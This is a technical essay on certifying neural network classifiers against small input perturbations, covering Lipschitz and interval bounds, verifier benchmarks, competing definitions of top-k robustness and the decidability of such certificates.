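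In one dimension, the proof builds a sequence of points where the function is below 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, stopping if the infimum is found to be positive. If two later points were far apart, some point t from a finite grid would lie between them. By quasi-convexity, the value at t would be no greater than the larger of the values at those two points. This is impossible once both values are small enough, because the function is positive at every grid point. The sequence must therefore converge. The function is positive at the limit, so its values nearby can't keep shrinking toward zero, and the procedure must stop with a positive infimum. In higher dimensions, a slice through the set replaces t, and the proof proceeds one dimension at a time.

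*Brouwer's Fan Theorem and Convexity* (2018), by the same two authors, translates this back into sequences. It matches uniformly continuous functions with sets of finite sequences, so that positive functions correspond to bars and functions with a positive infimum correspond to bars that have a single depth. A weak form of convexity corresponds to a property called co-convexity, and the paper proves that every co-convex bar has a single depth.

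The lead of one label over another is convex if, for example, the winner's score is convex and the rival's is concave. If both scores are linear, the lead is also linear, so the result applies. In deep networks, the lead is generally neither convex nor concave.

If a lead is concave, its minimum over a box is at a corner, because every point of the box is a weighted average of the corners and a concave lead there is at least as large as the smallest lead at a corner. *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances* (Troxell, Alexandr and colleagues, 2026) uses this to build test networks with a known margin. A box has finitely many corners, so a concave lead that is positive at all of them has a positive minimum over the box. But a box in 100 dimensions has 2¹⁰⁰ corners, so the margin may still be slow to compute.

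### A bound from the rate of change

For most networks, then, the certifier must compute the uniform bound itself. One way is to limit how fast the lead can change. Suppose that d changes by at most K per unit of distance, so that |d(x′) − d(x)| ≤ K‖x′ − x‖. Every x′ in the ball is within ε of the centre x, which gives

d(x′) ≥ d(x) − K‖x′ − x‖ ≥ d(x) − Kε.

A number K is a Lipschitz bound for the lead d if moving the input by any distance changes d by at most K times that distance. The smallest such K is the Lipschitz constant. If the lead d(x) at the centre of a ball of radius ε is greater than Kε, then d(x) − Kε is a positive margin for the whole ball.

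A small network shows how much the choice of K matters. It has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, and two hidden units:

- h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂)
- h₂ = ReLU(x₁ − 2x₂)

Label A scores 2h₁ + h₂ and label B scores 1.5h₁ + 2h₂. At the centre, x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0.5, so h₁ is 1.5 and h₂ is 0. A scores 3 and B scores 2.25, so A leads by 0.75. Each input may change by at most ε = 0.1.

The lead is 0.5h₁ − h₂. Where h₂ is 0, this equals 0.5x₁ + 0.5x₂, which changes by at most 1 when each input moves by at most 1. Where h₂ is positive, it equals −0.5x₁ + 2.5x₂, which changes by at most 0.5 + 2.5 = 3 for the same movement. With K = 3, A's lead is at least 0.75 − 0.3 = 0.45 throughout the ball.

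The same calculation for the separate scores gives 4 for A and 6 for B. Leino and colleagues' basic certificate adds these rates, which allows the lead to fall by (4 + 6) × 0.1 = 1 and makes the lower bound −0.25. The certificate fails because it allows A's score to fall and B's to rise at their maximum rates simultaneously, although both scores depend on the same inputs. Leino and colleagues also describe a tighter version that bounds the rate of change of each score difference directly.

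Such a calculation isn't feasible by hand for large networks. Leino and colleagues instead take the largest factor by which each layer can stretch a change, counting each ReLU layer as 1, and multiply these factors to get an upper bound. Three layers with factors 2, 3 and 2 give a bound of 12. The true constant may be much smaller, since a change that one layer stretches fully may hardly grow in the next.

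One can compute a single constant for the whole input space in advance and use it for every image, or use more computation to find a smaller one for each ball. Leino and colleagues prove that if local constants certify a finite set of inputs, another classifier exists that assigns those inputs the same labels and certifies them all with one global constant. They acknowledge that training may not find that classifier.

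K can safely be too large, but an underestimate can certify a label that an attacker can change. Zhou and colleagues cite CLEVER, a statistical method that scales to large networks but may seriously underestimate the constant. They also cite results that finding the exact constant of a ReLU network is NP-hard, and that even a good approximation is hard to compute. Their own method gives a sound bound and protects against rounding error, but it does not scale to large networks.

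### Interval bounds

An interval method computes lower and upper bounds on the values in a network, one layer at a time. The lower bound of a weighted sum uses the lower bound of each input with a positive weight and the upper bound of each input with a negative weight. The upper bound uses the opposite choices. A ReLU never decreases as its input grows, so applying it to both bounds of its input gives the bounds of its output.

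In the small network, x₁ lies between 0.9 and 1.1 and x₂ between 0.4 and 0.6, so x₁ + x₂ is between 1.3 and 1.7, and x₁ − 2x₂ is between −0.3 and 0.3. The ReLU changes the second range to 0 to 0.3.

| Quantity | At the centre | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| h₁ | 1.5 | 1.3 | 1.7 |
| h₂ | 0 | 0 | 0.3 |
| A = 2h₁ + h₂ | 3 | 2.6 | 3.7 |
| B = 1.5h₁ + 2h₂ | 2.25 | 1.95 | 3.15 |
| A − B = 0.5h₁ − h₂ | 0.75 | 0.35 | 0.85 |

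Subtracting B's upper bound from A's lower bound gives 2.6 − 3.15 = −0.55, which does not certify that A wins. The lower bound on the difference itself is 0.35, so A wins by at least 0.35 throughout the ball.

The separate bounds combine two scores that cannot occur together. A's lowest score needs h₁ = 1.3 and h₂ = 0, while B's highest needs h₁ = 1.7 and h₂ = 0.3. Subtracting the formulas before taking bounds means both scores use the same values of h₁ and h₂. The direct bound is therefore never worse than the separate ones, and it is tighter when the two scores share hidden units with weights of the same sign.

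The direct bound of 0.35 is below the true minimum of 0.45 because it combines the lowest h₁, which requires x₁ = 0.9, with the highest h₂, which requires x₁ = 1.1. A verifier can reach 0.45 by splitting the ball according to the sign of x₁ − 2x₂. If this expression is negative or zero, h₂ is 0 and the lead is at least 0.5 × 1.3 = 0.65. If it is positive, the lead is −0.5x₁ + 2.5x₂, which is at least −0.55 + 1 = 0.45. The two cases cover the ball, so 0.45 is a uniform margin. Verifiers such as α,β-CROWN split the problem in this way until every part has a positive bound.

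Troxell and colleagues built a family of networks in which bounding each unit separately loses information that the units share. Two units receive the same number s but add different constants to it before the ReLU. For example, take ReLU(s + 0.5) and ReLU(s − 0.5), with s between −1 and 1. The first is never smaller than the second, so their difference is at least 0. Bounding them separately gives ranges of 0 to 1.5 and 0 to 0.5, so the lower bound on the difference is only −0.5. The winning label's score is a positive constant plus an average of many such differences, and its rivals always score 0, so it clearly wins. Yet none of five leading verifiers certified more than 36 of the 46 networks of this kind.

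### Highway against river

In the satellite example, the lower bound on highway's lead over river is 0.2 − 0.6 = −0.4, so the top label remains uncertified.

If the 0.6 comes from a Lipschitz bound, a smaller ball would help, because the bound shrinks in proportion to the radius and highway is certified at any radius below a third of ε. A direct bound on the difference might also help at the original radius if highway and river share most of their hidden units, but it would have to show that the lead changes by less than 0.2. No improvement in the bounds can certify highway if the two labels tie somewhere in the ball.

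### What verifiers do as the margin shrinks

Troxell and colleagues generate test networks for which the answer is known beforehand, so a timeout on a robust label counts as a failure of the verifier. They ran five verifiers (α,β-CROWN, Marabou, NeuralSAT, PyRAT and nnenum) on 225 such instances with a limit of 600 seconds each. α,β-CROWN certified 193 and timed out on the other 32.

In a separate experiment, they varied the distance between the ball and the decision boundary. They used polynomial networks, whose units raise numbers to a power instead of applying a ReLU. They picked a point on the boundary, placed the centre of the ball 0.02 away from it, and set the radius to 0.02 − δ, so the buffer δ is the gap between the ball and that point. α,β-CROWN, with a limit of 300 seconds, gave the following results for networks with 100 inputs, 100 hidden units and degree 10.

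| Buffer δ | Certified | Mean time, with timeouts | Mean time of certified runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 5 of 5 | 7.88 s | 7.88 s |
| 0.001 | 4 of 5 | 66.72 s | 6.58 s |
| 0.0001 | 1 of 5 | 248.96 s | 7.94 s |

The certified runs took about the same time at every buffer, so the rise in the overall mean comes from timeouts. The table shows a trend, but it has too few instances to give a reliable rate. The buffer measures distance between inputs, and the experiment doesn't report the corresponding gap between scores. Reducing the buffer also enlarges the ball slightly, from a radius of 0.015 to 0.0199.

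These polynomial instances also have weaker guarantees than the rest of the collection. Troxell and colleagues checked for other parts of the boundary inside the ball by searching numerically from 50 random starting points, and they discarded an instance if they found a near-tie. This is good evidence that the remaining instances are robust, but not a proof, so one of the instances that timed out could contain a real tie.

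Timeouts can have causes other than a small buffer. With δ held at 0.005, α,β-CROWN certified all five instances up to degree 16, but only two of five at degree 22, where the boundary can be more complicated. But all five verifiers certified all 50 networks whose layers each shrink any change to the input, even with guaranteed margins as small as 0.0001. In those networks, the effect of a perturbation shrinks with depth, so even simple bounds can be tight.

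The margin has to be compared with the looseness of the bounds. Troxell and colleagues measure this relative looseness by subtracting the interval lower bound from the lowest lead found by sampling, then dividing by that lead. If we use the small network's true minimum of 0.45 instead of a sampled one, the ratio is 0.1/0.45, or about 0.2, for the direct bound and 1/0.45, or about 2.2, for the separate bounds. When the lead is positive, a ratio below 1 means that the interval bound is also positive and no splitting is needed. The ratio was at least 200,000 for the last 16 of 90 instances in a benchmark of handwritten digits.

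Very close to the boundary, some verifiers gave wrong answers instead of timing out. For small ReLU networks, Troxell and colleagues computed the exact radius at which another label first ties with the winning one, then set ε to 0.999 of that radius. Several verifiers reported a violation even though the label was robust, mostly because of their numerical tolerances. Such an error is less dangerous than certifying a label that isn't robust.

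Setting ε above the exact radius exposed a false certificate from one popular tool. The tool appeared to return only the result for the last rival label it checked. If an earlier rival could overtake the winning label and the last could not, the tool reported that the winning label was safe. The developers have since corrected the error.

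## What exactly can a top-k certificate say?

In the satellite image, highway's lead over river is too small to certify, but both labels score far above the rest. Each score can change by at most 0.3 within the ball, so neither falls below 3.6, and pasture, the next-highest label, never rises above 1.3. Highway and river are therefore the two highest-scoring labels at every input in the ball, although either may come first.

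Three different statements are true of this image: highway stays among the top two labels, the top two labels stay the same, and the winner is always highway or river. For other images, one of these can be true and another false. Papers on top-k certificates differ in which one they prove.

Let Tₖ(x′) be the top-k set at x′, and let B be the ball around the input x. The symbol ∀ means "for every" and ∃ means "there is".

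| Claim | In symbols | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Label retention | ∀x′ ∈ B: l ∈ Tₖ(x′) | The label l is always in the top k |
| Set invariance | ∀x′ ∈ B: Tₖ(x′) = Tₖ(x) | The top-k set never changes |
| Relaxed top-K robustness | ∃k ≤ K, ∀x′ ∈ B: Tₖ(x′) = Tₖ(x) | For at least one k up to K, the top-k set never changes |
| Affinity robustness | ∃k, ∃S ∈ 𝒮: Tₖ(x) ⊆ S and ∀x′ ∈ B: Tₖ(x′) = Tₖ(x) | Some top-k set never changes and lies inside a permitted group S |
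| Winner containment | ∀x′ ∈ B: argmax(x′) ⊆ A | Every winner is in the set A |

Label retention, set invariance and winner containment are working names, since the literature has no settled terms for them.

### Keeping a named label in the list

Jia, Cao and colleagues (2019), in *Certified Robustness for Top-k Predictions against Adversarial Perturbations via Randomized Smoothing*, derived the first certified radius for top-k predictions. Given an image and the user's choice of a label l and a number k, they compute a radius within which l stays among the top k labels. Their classifier ranks labels not by scores but by the probability that each comes out when random noise is added to the image. The label l can be any of the top k labels, and need not be the correct one or the one ranked first.

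Retention with k = 2 still allows an attacker to push l from first place to second and put any other label first. Suppose pasture scores 2 everywhere in the ball, and each of the other three labels scores above 2 only in its own separate part of the ball. Pasture is then always first or second, yet every label ranks first somewhere.

*Scalable and Precise Patch Robustness Certification for Deep Learning Models* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2025) makes the same kind of claim about patch attacks, in which the attacker may change the pixels inside one region of the image arbitrarily but none outside it. It calls an image k-certified if the true label stays in the top k under every such change. Its example applications are shopping apps that find a product from a photograph and apps that identify medicinal herbs. In its illustrations, a patch moves the right product to second place on one shopping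 site and out of the top two on another. A top-2 guarantee would rule out only the second attack. It would also allow a toxic herb to appear above the right one, which is among the harms the paper mentions. When k equals the number of labels, 1,000 for ImageNet, the guarantee is trivial.

### Keeping the whole set

*Relaxing Local Robustness* (Leino and Fredrikson, 2021) defines a classifier as top-k robust at x if its top-k set stays the same under every allowed perturbation of x. Checking this doesn't require the true label, but the user must fix k in advance. The labels within the set can change order, so an attacker may be able to choose which of them wins. In the satellite image with k = 2, the attacker may be able to make river win, but not pasture.

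Because the top-k set has a fixed size, a new label can enter only if another leaves. The set therefore stays the same exactly when every label in Tₖ(x) remains in it. Leino and Fredrikson use this fact in their *Supplementary Material* to adapt the method of Jia and colleagues. They compute a radius for each of the k labels and take the smallest.

One might expect set invariance to become easier to satisfy as k grows, because that is how accuracy behaves. If the top label is correct, the correct label is also among the top two. But a classifier can be top-1 robust at an input without being top-2 robust there. Let z run from −1 to 1 across the ball, with the centre at 0, and suppose the scores are:

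- highway: 4.1
- river: 1.2 − 0.3z
- pasture: 1.0 + 0.3z
- forest: 0.5

Highway leads by at least 2.6 throughout. At the centre the top two are highway and river, but at z = 1 river has dropped to 0.9 and pasture has risen to 1.3, so the top two are highway and pasture.

Leino and Fredrikson illustrate the same point with a diagram in which arrows bound how far each score can move. In the example above, pasture does pass river, but arrows long enough for the third label to pass the second mean only that top-2 robustness is unproved, since the scores might never move that far.

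The original satellite image shows the opposite pattern: its top-2 set is certified, but its top label is not. Tₖ can change only if a label outside the top k overtakes one inside it. A large gap between places k and k + 1 does not show how large the gap is at any other k.

Leino and Fredrikson define Tₖ(x) as the set of labels that score at least as high as the one in place k, so T₁ has two members when highway and river tie for first place. Their certificate compares each label in the set with each label outside it. If highway and river both score 4 at the centre of the ball and pasture scores 1, the comparison can succeed for k = 1 even though highway alone wins at some nearby inputs and river alone at others. The correctness proof assumes "without loss of generality" that all scores differ, which excludes this case. Requiring Tₖ(x) to have exactly k members repairs the argument, and the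 implications below assume this.

### Letting k vary from image to image

Requiring the top-k set to stay the same for a fixed k does not relax local robustness, so Leino and Fredrikson fix only an upper limit K. An input is relaxed-top-K robust if at least one of the sets T₁, …, T_K stays the same throughout the ball. With K = 1, this is local robustness, apart from ties. Raising K only adds ways to qualify, so the definition relaxes local robustness. In the satellite example, with K = 2, the original image qualifies through k = 2 and the modified one through k = 1.

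The user sees a set of at most K labels, or ⊥ if none of the sets is certified as constant. The certificate doesn't depend on the true label. An attacker can still choose the winner from within the set, and the size of the set limits how many choices the attacker may have. Sometimes more than one set is constant. If both {highway} and {highway, river} are, highway is always first and river is always second.

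Affinity robustness also restricts which labels may share a set. People choose a collection 𝒮 of permitted label groups beforehand, and the constant top-k set must fit inside one of them. The size of the set can vary, up to that of the largest group. For CIFAR-100, an image dataset with 100 labels, Leino and Fredrikson suggest using its 20 superclasses, each of which contains five related labels. For satellite images, they suggest grouping labels that can occur in the same picture, such as highway and pasture.

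Suppose the permitted groups are {highway, river} and {pasture, forest}. If highway and forest are the top two labels everywhere in the ball but their order changes, the input is relaxed-top-2 robust but not affinity robust. Affinity robustness still allows an attacker to change the prediction from highway to river, because whoever chose the groups accepted that confusion in advance.

The choice of groups determines how strong the claim is. Affinity robustness is the same as relaxed top-K robustness if 𝒮 contains every set of K labels, and the same as local robustness if 𝒮 contains only single labels. A label that belongs to no group cannot appear in a certified set, however large its lead, so Leino and Fredrikson usually assume that each label has at least one group.

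### Keeping the winner in a set

Winner containment is the claim that no label outside a chosen set A ever wins or ties for first place. The user chooses A from knowledge of the task or by taking the highest-scoring labels. The claim requires neither a true label nor a value of k, although the size of A plays a similar role to k. It still allows an attacker to make any member of A the winner and to reorder all the labels below first place, even moving a member of A to last place.

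Engineers checked claims of this kind before anyone proposed relaxed top-K robustness. The neural networks in ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, score five advisories: clear of conflict, weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right. The advisory with the lowest score wins. *Reluplex* (2017) presents a neural network verifier and uses it to test ten properties of these networks. Two of the properties require that the network never advise "clear of conflict" when an intruder is directly ahead, so the winner must be one of the four turns.

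*Formal Security Analysis of Neural Networks using Symbolic Intervals* (2018) lists further properties for aircraft with a large vertical separation. The network must never advise a strong turn, which leaves three possible winners. If its previous advisory was "weak left", it must repeat that advisory or advise "clear of conflict", which leaves two. These properties cover much larger regions than a perturbation ball. The region for the ban on strong turns, given in *SpecRepair* (2021), includes intruders at every angle.

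*SpecRepair* also writes the ban as a formula, in which the lowest score among the strong turns must exceed the lowest among the other advisories. For a classifier where the highest score wins, the corresponding condition for a set A is

max over i in A of sᵢ(x′) > max over j outside A of sⱼ(x′), for every x′ in the ball.

Set invariance, with A = Tₖ(x), replaces the first max with a min:

min over i in A of sᵢ(x′) > max over j outside A of sⱼ(x′), for every x′ in the ball.

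Set invariance requires every label in A to beat every label outside A. Winner containment requires only that at least one label in A beat every label outside A, and that label can differ between inputs.

One can also show winner containment by excluding labels. *DeepSafe* (Gopinath, Katz and colleagues, 2017) defines targeted robustness, which means that no input in a region receives a given unwanted label. Its example is a car that must never mistake a green traffic light for a red one, although mistaking it for yellow may be tolerable. Excluding red leaves {green, yellow} as the possible winners. Each further exclusion shrinks the set, and once only one label is left, the region is robust in the ordinary sense.

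### Which claims follow from which

Suppose highway alone has the highest score at every input in the ball. Then T₁ is always {highway}, so the input is relaxed-top-K robust for every K. Highway also stays in the top k for every k, and any set containing highway contains every winner. If highway belongs to a permitted group, affinity robustness also follows. Set invariance can still fail for k = 2, as in the example with river and pasture.

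Set invariance for some k implies that each label in Tₖ(x) is retained. It also implies winner containment, because any winner at x′ belongs to Tₖ(x′), which equals Tₖ(x). Relaxed top-K robustness therefore keeps the winner within a known set of at most K labels.

The converse is false, even with a comfortable margin. Consider a small ReLU network with one input z between −1 and 1:

- highway: 3 − z − 2·ReLU(z)
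- river: 3 + z − 2·ReLU(−z)
- pasture: 2
- forest: 1

| | z = −1 | z = 0 | z = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highway | 4 | 3 | 0 |
| River | 0 | 3 | 4 |
| Pasture | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Forest | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Top 2 | highway, pasture | highway, river | river, pasture |
| Top 3 | highway, pasture, forest | highway, river, pasture | river, pasture, forest |

Highway scores above 3 when z is negative, river scores above 3 when z is positive, and they tie at 3 when z is 0. The winner is therefore always highway or river, and it leads pasture by at least 1. But the top label, the top two and the top three all change across the ball. Only the set of all four labels stays constant, and it excludes nothing. Winner containment is thus strictly weaker than relaxed top-K robustness for every useful K.

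Winner containment does not imply retention, since highway falls from first place to last in the same network. Retention does not guarantee winner containment in a small set either. In the earlier example, pasture was always first or second, but every label won somewhere.

The difference between winner containment and set invariance matters for the aircraft advisories. Leino and Fredrikson consider a ball safe if the advisory changes by no more than one step to the left or right, for example from "left" to "clear of conflict". They express this as affinity robustness with each pair of adjacent advisories as a permitted group. Affinity robustness is sufficient for this purpose but stricter than necessary. The top advisory could alternate between "left" and "clear of conflict" while some other advisory takes second place, as pasture did at both ends of the table. An affinity certifier must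 then return ⊥, even though the network never gives an advisory outside the pair.

### One k for the ball, or one for each input

The definition of relaxed top-K robustness in the first table uses a single k for the whole ball. Leino and Fredrikson's formal definition instead requires that, for every x′ in the ball, there is a k ≤ K such that Tₖ(x′) = Tₖ(x). Read literally, this permits a different k for each x′. The quantifiers appear in this order in both the June 2021 preprint and the published NeurIPS version.

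Leino and Fredrikson use one k in both their explanation and their certificate. They explain that an input qualifies if it is top-k robust for some k from 1 to K, and that the network can output a set that stays the same under perturbation. To certify an input, they look for one k with a positive margin. In the correctness proof, they restate the goal as showing that a single k works for all x′, and then prove it.

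The two orders can give different results. Let K = 2, let z again run from −1 to 1 with the centre at 0, and let the scores be 3 for highway, 2 + 2z for river and 1 for pasture.

| | Order of the labels | Top 1 | Top 2 | Same as at the centre |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| z = 0 | highway, river, pasture | highway | highway, river | both |
| z = −1 | highway, pasture, river | highway | highway, pasture | top 1 only |
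| z = 1 | river, highway, pasture | river | highway, river | top 2 only |

T₁ matches the centre when z is below 0.5, and T₂ does when z is above −0.5, so at least one of them matches at every z and the literal definition holds. But T₁ changes towards one end of the ball and T₂ towards the other, so neither k = 1 nor k = 2 gives a constant set of labels to report for the whole ball.

The literal version is still informative. For K = 2, ties aside, it holds exactly when the label that wins at the centre stays in the top two and every winner in the ball comes from the top two at the centre. For larger K, it also implies that every winner belongs to T_K(x), because T_K(x) contains all the smaller top-k sets. The converse is false. For K = 2, suppose the scores for river and pasture stay at 2 and 1 while the score for highway falls from 3 at the centre to 0 at the edge. The winner is always highway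 or river, which are the top two at the centre. At the edge, however, the top label is river and the top two are river and pasture, and neither set matches the corresponding set at the centre.

The definition of affinity robustness has its quantifiers in the same order, so k may again depend on x′. The definition also lets the permitted group depend on x′, but a single group works for every x′. The sets Tₖ(x) are nested, so a group that contains the largest one used also contains the others.

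This problem does not affect the published certificates, because they establish the single k. But a new verifier written from the definition alone could accept the input in the table even though no set of at most two labels stays constant.

Constructive mathematicians require different evidence for the two versions. A proof that a single k works for every x′ must supply that k, whereas a proof that every x′ has a suitable k need only supply a method for finding one from x′. In the example, a program can compute z with an error of at most 0.25, return 1 if the approximation is at most 0, and return 2 otherwise. If it returns 1, z is at most 0.25, and if it returns 2, z is above −0.25, so the answer is always correct. As with cotransitivity, the program always stops because the two ranges overlap.

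This method does not help a user who wants one set for the whole ball, because the certifier must output the set before an attacker chooses x′. The claim is that a certain set never changes, so its witness must identify that set, which requires a single k. Leino and Fredrikson do not discuss constructive proof, but this reading follows from their description of the output.

A similar change of order separated a win at every point from a uniform margin, but in ordinary mathematics those two are equivalent on a closed ball. The same is not true for the choice of k, because k = 1 can work on one piece of the ball and k = 2 on another without either working on both.

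### Does the certificate need the true label?

To evaluate their method, Jia and colleagues count a test image as certified at a given radius if its true label stays in the top k within that radius. Leino and Fredrikson object that nobody can check this when the classifier is in use, because the true labels are unknown, and they conclude that certification must not depend on the true label. They also reject using the predicted label instead, because top-k predictions are meant for cases where any of the k labels might be right.

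The objection applies to the evaluation, not the theorem. Jia and colleagues prove their result for an arbitrary label, and their certification program takes the label as an input. They use the true label only to calculate accuracy over a test set. Leino and Fredrikson need true labels for this too, because their measure, verified-robust accuracy, is the fraction of inputs on which the classifier is both correct and robust.

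The objection is reasonable for an individual new image, though. Certified top-5 accuracy is the share of test images whose true label is guaranteed to stay among the top five. A user with a new image cannot tell whether its true label has that guarantee. With relaxed top-K robustness, the network returns either a set of labels or ⊥ for each image, so the user can see which one the new image received.

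Retention can still be useful without a true label if the certifier checks each label in the list separately. In the example where highway leads by 2.6 and pasture overtakes river, highway stays in the top two throughout the ball and river does not. A user who sees both results learns which entry is secure. Taking the smallest radius over the list, as Leino and Fredrikson propose, would show only that the list might change.

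Retention is also useful for a label that matters whether or not it is correct. Suppose a car slows down whenever "red" is among the top two labels for a traffic light. Its engineers can try to certify that "red" stays in the top two throughout the ball around the camera image, without knowing the colour of the light. If an attacker has already pushed "red" into third place, it has no top-two place to retain. To guard against this, the engineers could make the car slow down unless the certifier proves that "red" stays outside the top two throughout the ball.

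## Is a top-k claim easier to decide?

If highway and river tie for first place, no finite computation can prove that either wins alone, but a program can still prove that they have the two highest scores. For a fixed k, however, top-k claims are also undecidable, because the same difficulty arises when two labels tie for places k and k + 1. Top-k claims are easier only in more limited ways. Some compare labels further apart in the ranking, and some let the program choose the size of the set.

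### A tie further down the list

A top-k claim can be harder to decide than a unique winner. Suppose a classifier gives an image a score of 9 for highway and 4 for both river and pasture. A program that computes each score with an error of at most 0.1 can prove that highway is the only winner. It can never prove that highway and river are the top two, even with more precision, because river and pasture are exactly tied.

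Naming a top-2 set is also hard in general, even if either answer is acceptable in a tie. When highway is far ahead, the program still has to name whichever of river and pasture scores at least as high as the other. For arbitrary real numbers, this is equivalent to LLPO. The kth highest score is computable, since a program can find the lowest score in every group of k labels and then take the highest of these. As with first place, the program can compute this score to any accuracy without determining which label has it.

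The same is true of claims about a whole ball. The argument here uses only the definitions and is not taken from the literature on classifiers. Suppose highway is the only winner at the centre of the ball, and add K − 1 labels whose scores always equal highway's. The top-K set at the centre is then highway and its copies. This set stays the same throughout the ball exactly when highway outscores every original rival at every point in the ball. The same condition determines whether every winner belongs to the set. It also determines whether relaxed top-K robustness holds, because a smaller top-k set would have to separate labels with equal scores.

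For label retention, we instead add K − 1 labels with a constant score higher than any original label's. Highway is then guaranteed a place in the top K under any tie rule exactly when it outscores every other original label. So a procedure that could decide any one of these claims for any fixed K could also decide whether highway is the unique winner.

### The gap that each claim needs

The claims differ in which scores the certifier has to compare. Let s(1), s(2) and so on be the scores at the centre of the ball, from highest to lowest. Let c be the most that the difference between any two scores can change within the ball, which is 0.6 in the satellite example. The condition for set invariance is a simplified form of Leino and Fredrikson's certificate. The other rows apply the same reasoning to the other claims and do not come from a published source.

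| Claim for the whole ball | Sufficient condition | Proof |
|---|---|---|
| Unique winner | s(1) − s(2) > c | The winner leads every rival by at least s(1) − s(2), and no lead can shrink by more than c |
| Set invariance for k | s(k) − s(k+1) > c | Every label in the top k leads every label outside by at least s(k) − s(k+1), so none of them changes places |
| Retention in the top k of the label in place r | s(r) − s(k+1) > c | The label stays ahead of everything that starts below place k, so at most k − 1 labels can be above it |
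| Winner containment in the top K | s(1) − s(K+1) > c | The label that is first at the centre stays ahead of every label outside the top K, so none of those can win |
| Relaxed top-K robustness | s(1) − s(K+1) > Kc | This difference is the sum of K successive gaps, so at least one gap exceeds c, and the set above that gap is constant |

A certifier that uses only c and the scores at the centre cannot weaken the first four conditions. In the case of winner containment, suppose s(1) − s(K+1) is at most c. If the score of the label in place K + 1 rises by c/2 and every other score falls by c/2, no difference between scores changes by more than c, and that label at least ties for first place. A real network's scores may be unable to move this way, so a verifier that examines the network itself can sometimes certify more.

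In the satellite image, highway scores 4.1, river 3.9, pasture 1.0 and forest 0.5.

| k | s(k) − s(k+1) | Constant top-k set? | s(1) − s(k+1) | Every winner in the top k? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | not certified | 0.2 | not certified |
| 2 | 2.9 | certified | 3.1 | certified |
| 3 | 0.5 | not certified | 3.6 | certified |

Deciding whether the set contains the winner becomes easier as k grows, because the distance from first place to place k + 1 never shrinks, although the gap between neighbouring places can.

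Relaxed top-K robustness lies between set invariance and winner containment in strength. If all the scores are available, a certifier can use a weaker condition than the one in the table, because only one of the first K gaps between consecutive scores has to exceed c. With K = 2, c = 0.6 and scores of 4.0, 3.0 and 2.9, the top label is certified, although the distance from first to third is only 1.1, which is less than 2c. If only the distance from first place to place K + 1 is available, it has to exceed Kc to guarantee such a gap. Suppose K = 3 and four labels score 4.0, 3.4, 2.8 and 2.2, again with c = 0.6. The distance from first to fourth is 1.8, which is exactly 3c, and no gap exceeds 0.6. The certifier can't show that the top-1, top-2 or top-3 set is constant, although it can show that the fourth label never wins.

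When s(1) − s(K+1) exceeds Kc, a program can always find a suitable k, even if it can't tell which gap is the largest. Let η be a positive rational number such that s(1) − s(K+1) is at least Kc + η. Then at least one of the K gaps is c + η/K or more. The program computes every gap with an error of at most η/(3K) and picks the k with the largest approximation. The true gap at that k is at least c + η/(3K), so the top-k set is constant. Another run may pick a different k, but its top-k set will also be constant. If a user fixes k in advance, the program can't choose, and the gap at the user's k may be the only one that is too small.

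A top-k claim still has undecidable cases. The condition s(1) − s(K+1) > c is a strict inequality between real numbers, and if the two sides are equal, the search for a witness never ends. At a single image, where c is 0, they are equal only when K + 1 labels tie for first place, which is rarer than a tie between two. If two numbers describe each image, for example, two labels typically tie along a curve and three only at isolated points. But for a ball around an image, the search never ends if s(1) − s(K+1) equals c, and in the same example the images where this happens typically form a curve.

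### The possible-winner set

A program can give a correct answer for every input if it may choose how many labels to return. Suppose it has rational lower and upper bounds on each score that hold throughout the ball. Interval arithmetic that rounds lower bounds down and upper bounds up produces such bounds, and Zhou and colleagues use it in their software. The possible-winner set then consists of every label whose upper bound is at least as high as the largest lower bound.

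In the satellite example each score can move by 0.3 in either direction, and the largest lower bound is highway's, at 3.8.

| Label | Lower bound | Upper bound | Possible winner? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highway | 3.8 | 4.4 | yes |
| River | 3.6 | 4.2 | yes |
| Pasture | 0.7 | 1.3 | no |
| Forest | 0.2 | 0.8 | no |

The set contains every label that wins somewhere in the ball. Suppose label i has the highest score at some x′ in the ball. Its upper bound is at least that score, and every other label's lower bound is at most that score, because no other label scores higher at x′. Label i's upper bound is therefore at least every other label's lower bound, so i is in the set. The program always stops because it only compares finitely many rational numbers. The set is never empty because it includes the label with the largest lower bound.

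The size of the set depends on the scores. If the bounds lie c/2 above and below each label's score at the centre, a label belongs to the set exactly when it scores within c of the top label. The set then has at most K members exactly when s(1) − s(K+1) > c, which is the condition for winner containment. If a thousand labels tie for first place, the program returns all thousand, however precise its bounds are.

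Loose bounds can also keep a label in the possible-winner set when it never wins. In the small ReLU network with labels A and B, the separate interval bounds are 2.6 to 3.7 for A's score and 1.95 to 3.15 for B's. These intervals overlap, so the possible-winner set is {A, B}, although A wins throughout the ball.

Two runs can return different sets for the same input. Suppose an image's true scores are 4.1 for highway and 3.9 for river, and the program computes each score with an error of at most 0.1. If one run computes exactly 4.1 and 3.9, highway's lower bound and river's upper bound are both 4.0, and the program returns both labels. If another run computes 4.15 and 3.85, the bounds are 4.05 and 3.95, and the program returns only highway. Both sets are correct, and the difference between them doesn't mean that the image has changed.

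### A test that always stops

For a fixed k, a program can still give an answer every time if the user accepts a small tolerance δ. Let g be the amount by which the gap exceeds the movement allowed for, so that for set invariance

g = s(k) − s(k+1) − c.

The program computes g with an error of at most δ/4 and compares the result with δ/2. If the result is at least δ/2, then g is at least δ/4, and the program prints "certified" with δ/4 as the witness. Otherwise g is less than 3δ/4, and the program prints "gap below δ". This is cotransitivity applied to 0 and δ. The same test works for the other conditions in the table if g is the difference between their two sides.

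With δ = 0.1, the satellite image gives g = −0.4 for k = 1, so the program prints "gap below δ". For k = 2, g is 2.3, and the program certifies that the top two stay the same. If river scored 3.45, highway's lead would be 0.65 and g would be 0.05 for k = 1. The program could then print either answer, and either would be true.

"Gap below δ" means that g is either not positive or too small to matter to this user, so it doesn't show that the claim is false. If g is positive, rerunning the test with smaller and smaller δ will eventually produce a certificate. If g is 0, the answer is "gap below δ" every time, so by choosing δ the user in effect chooses when to stop looking for a witness.

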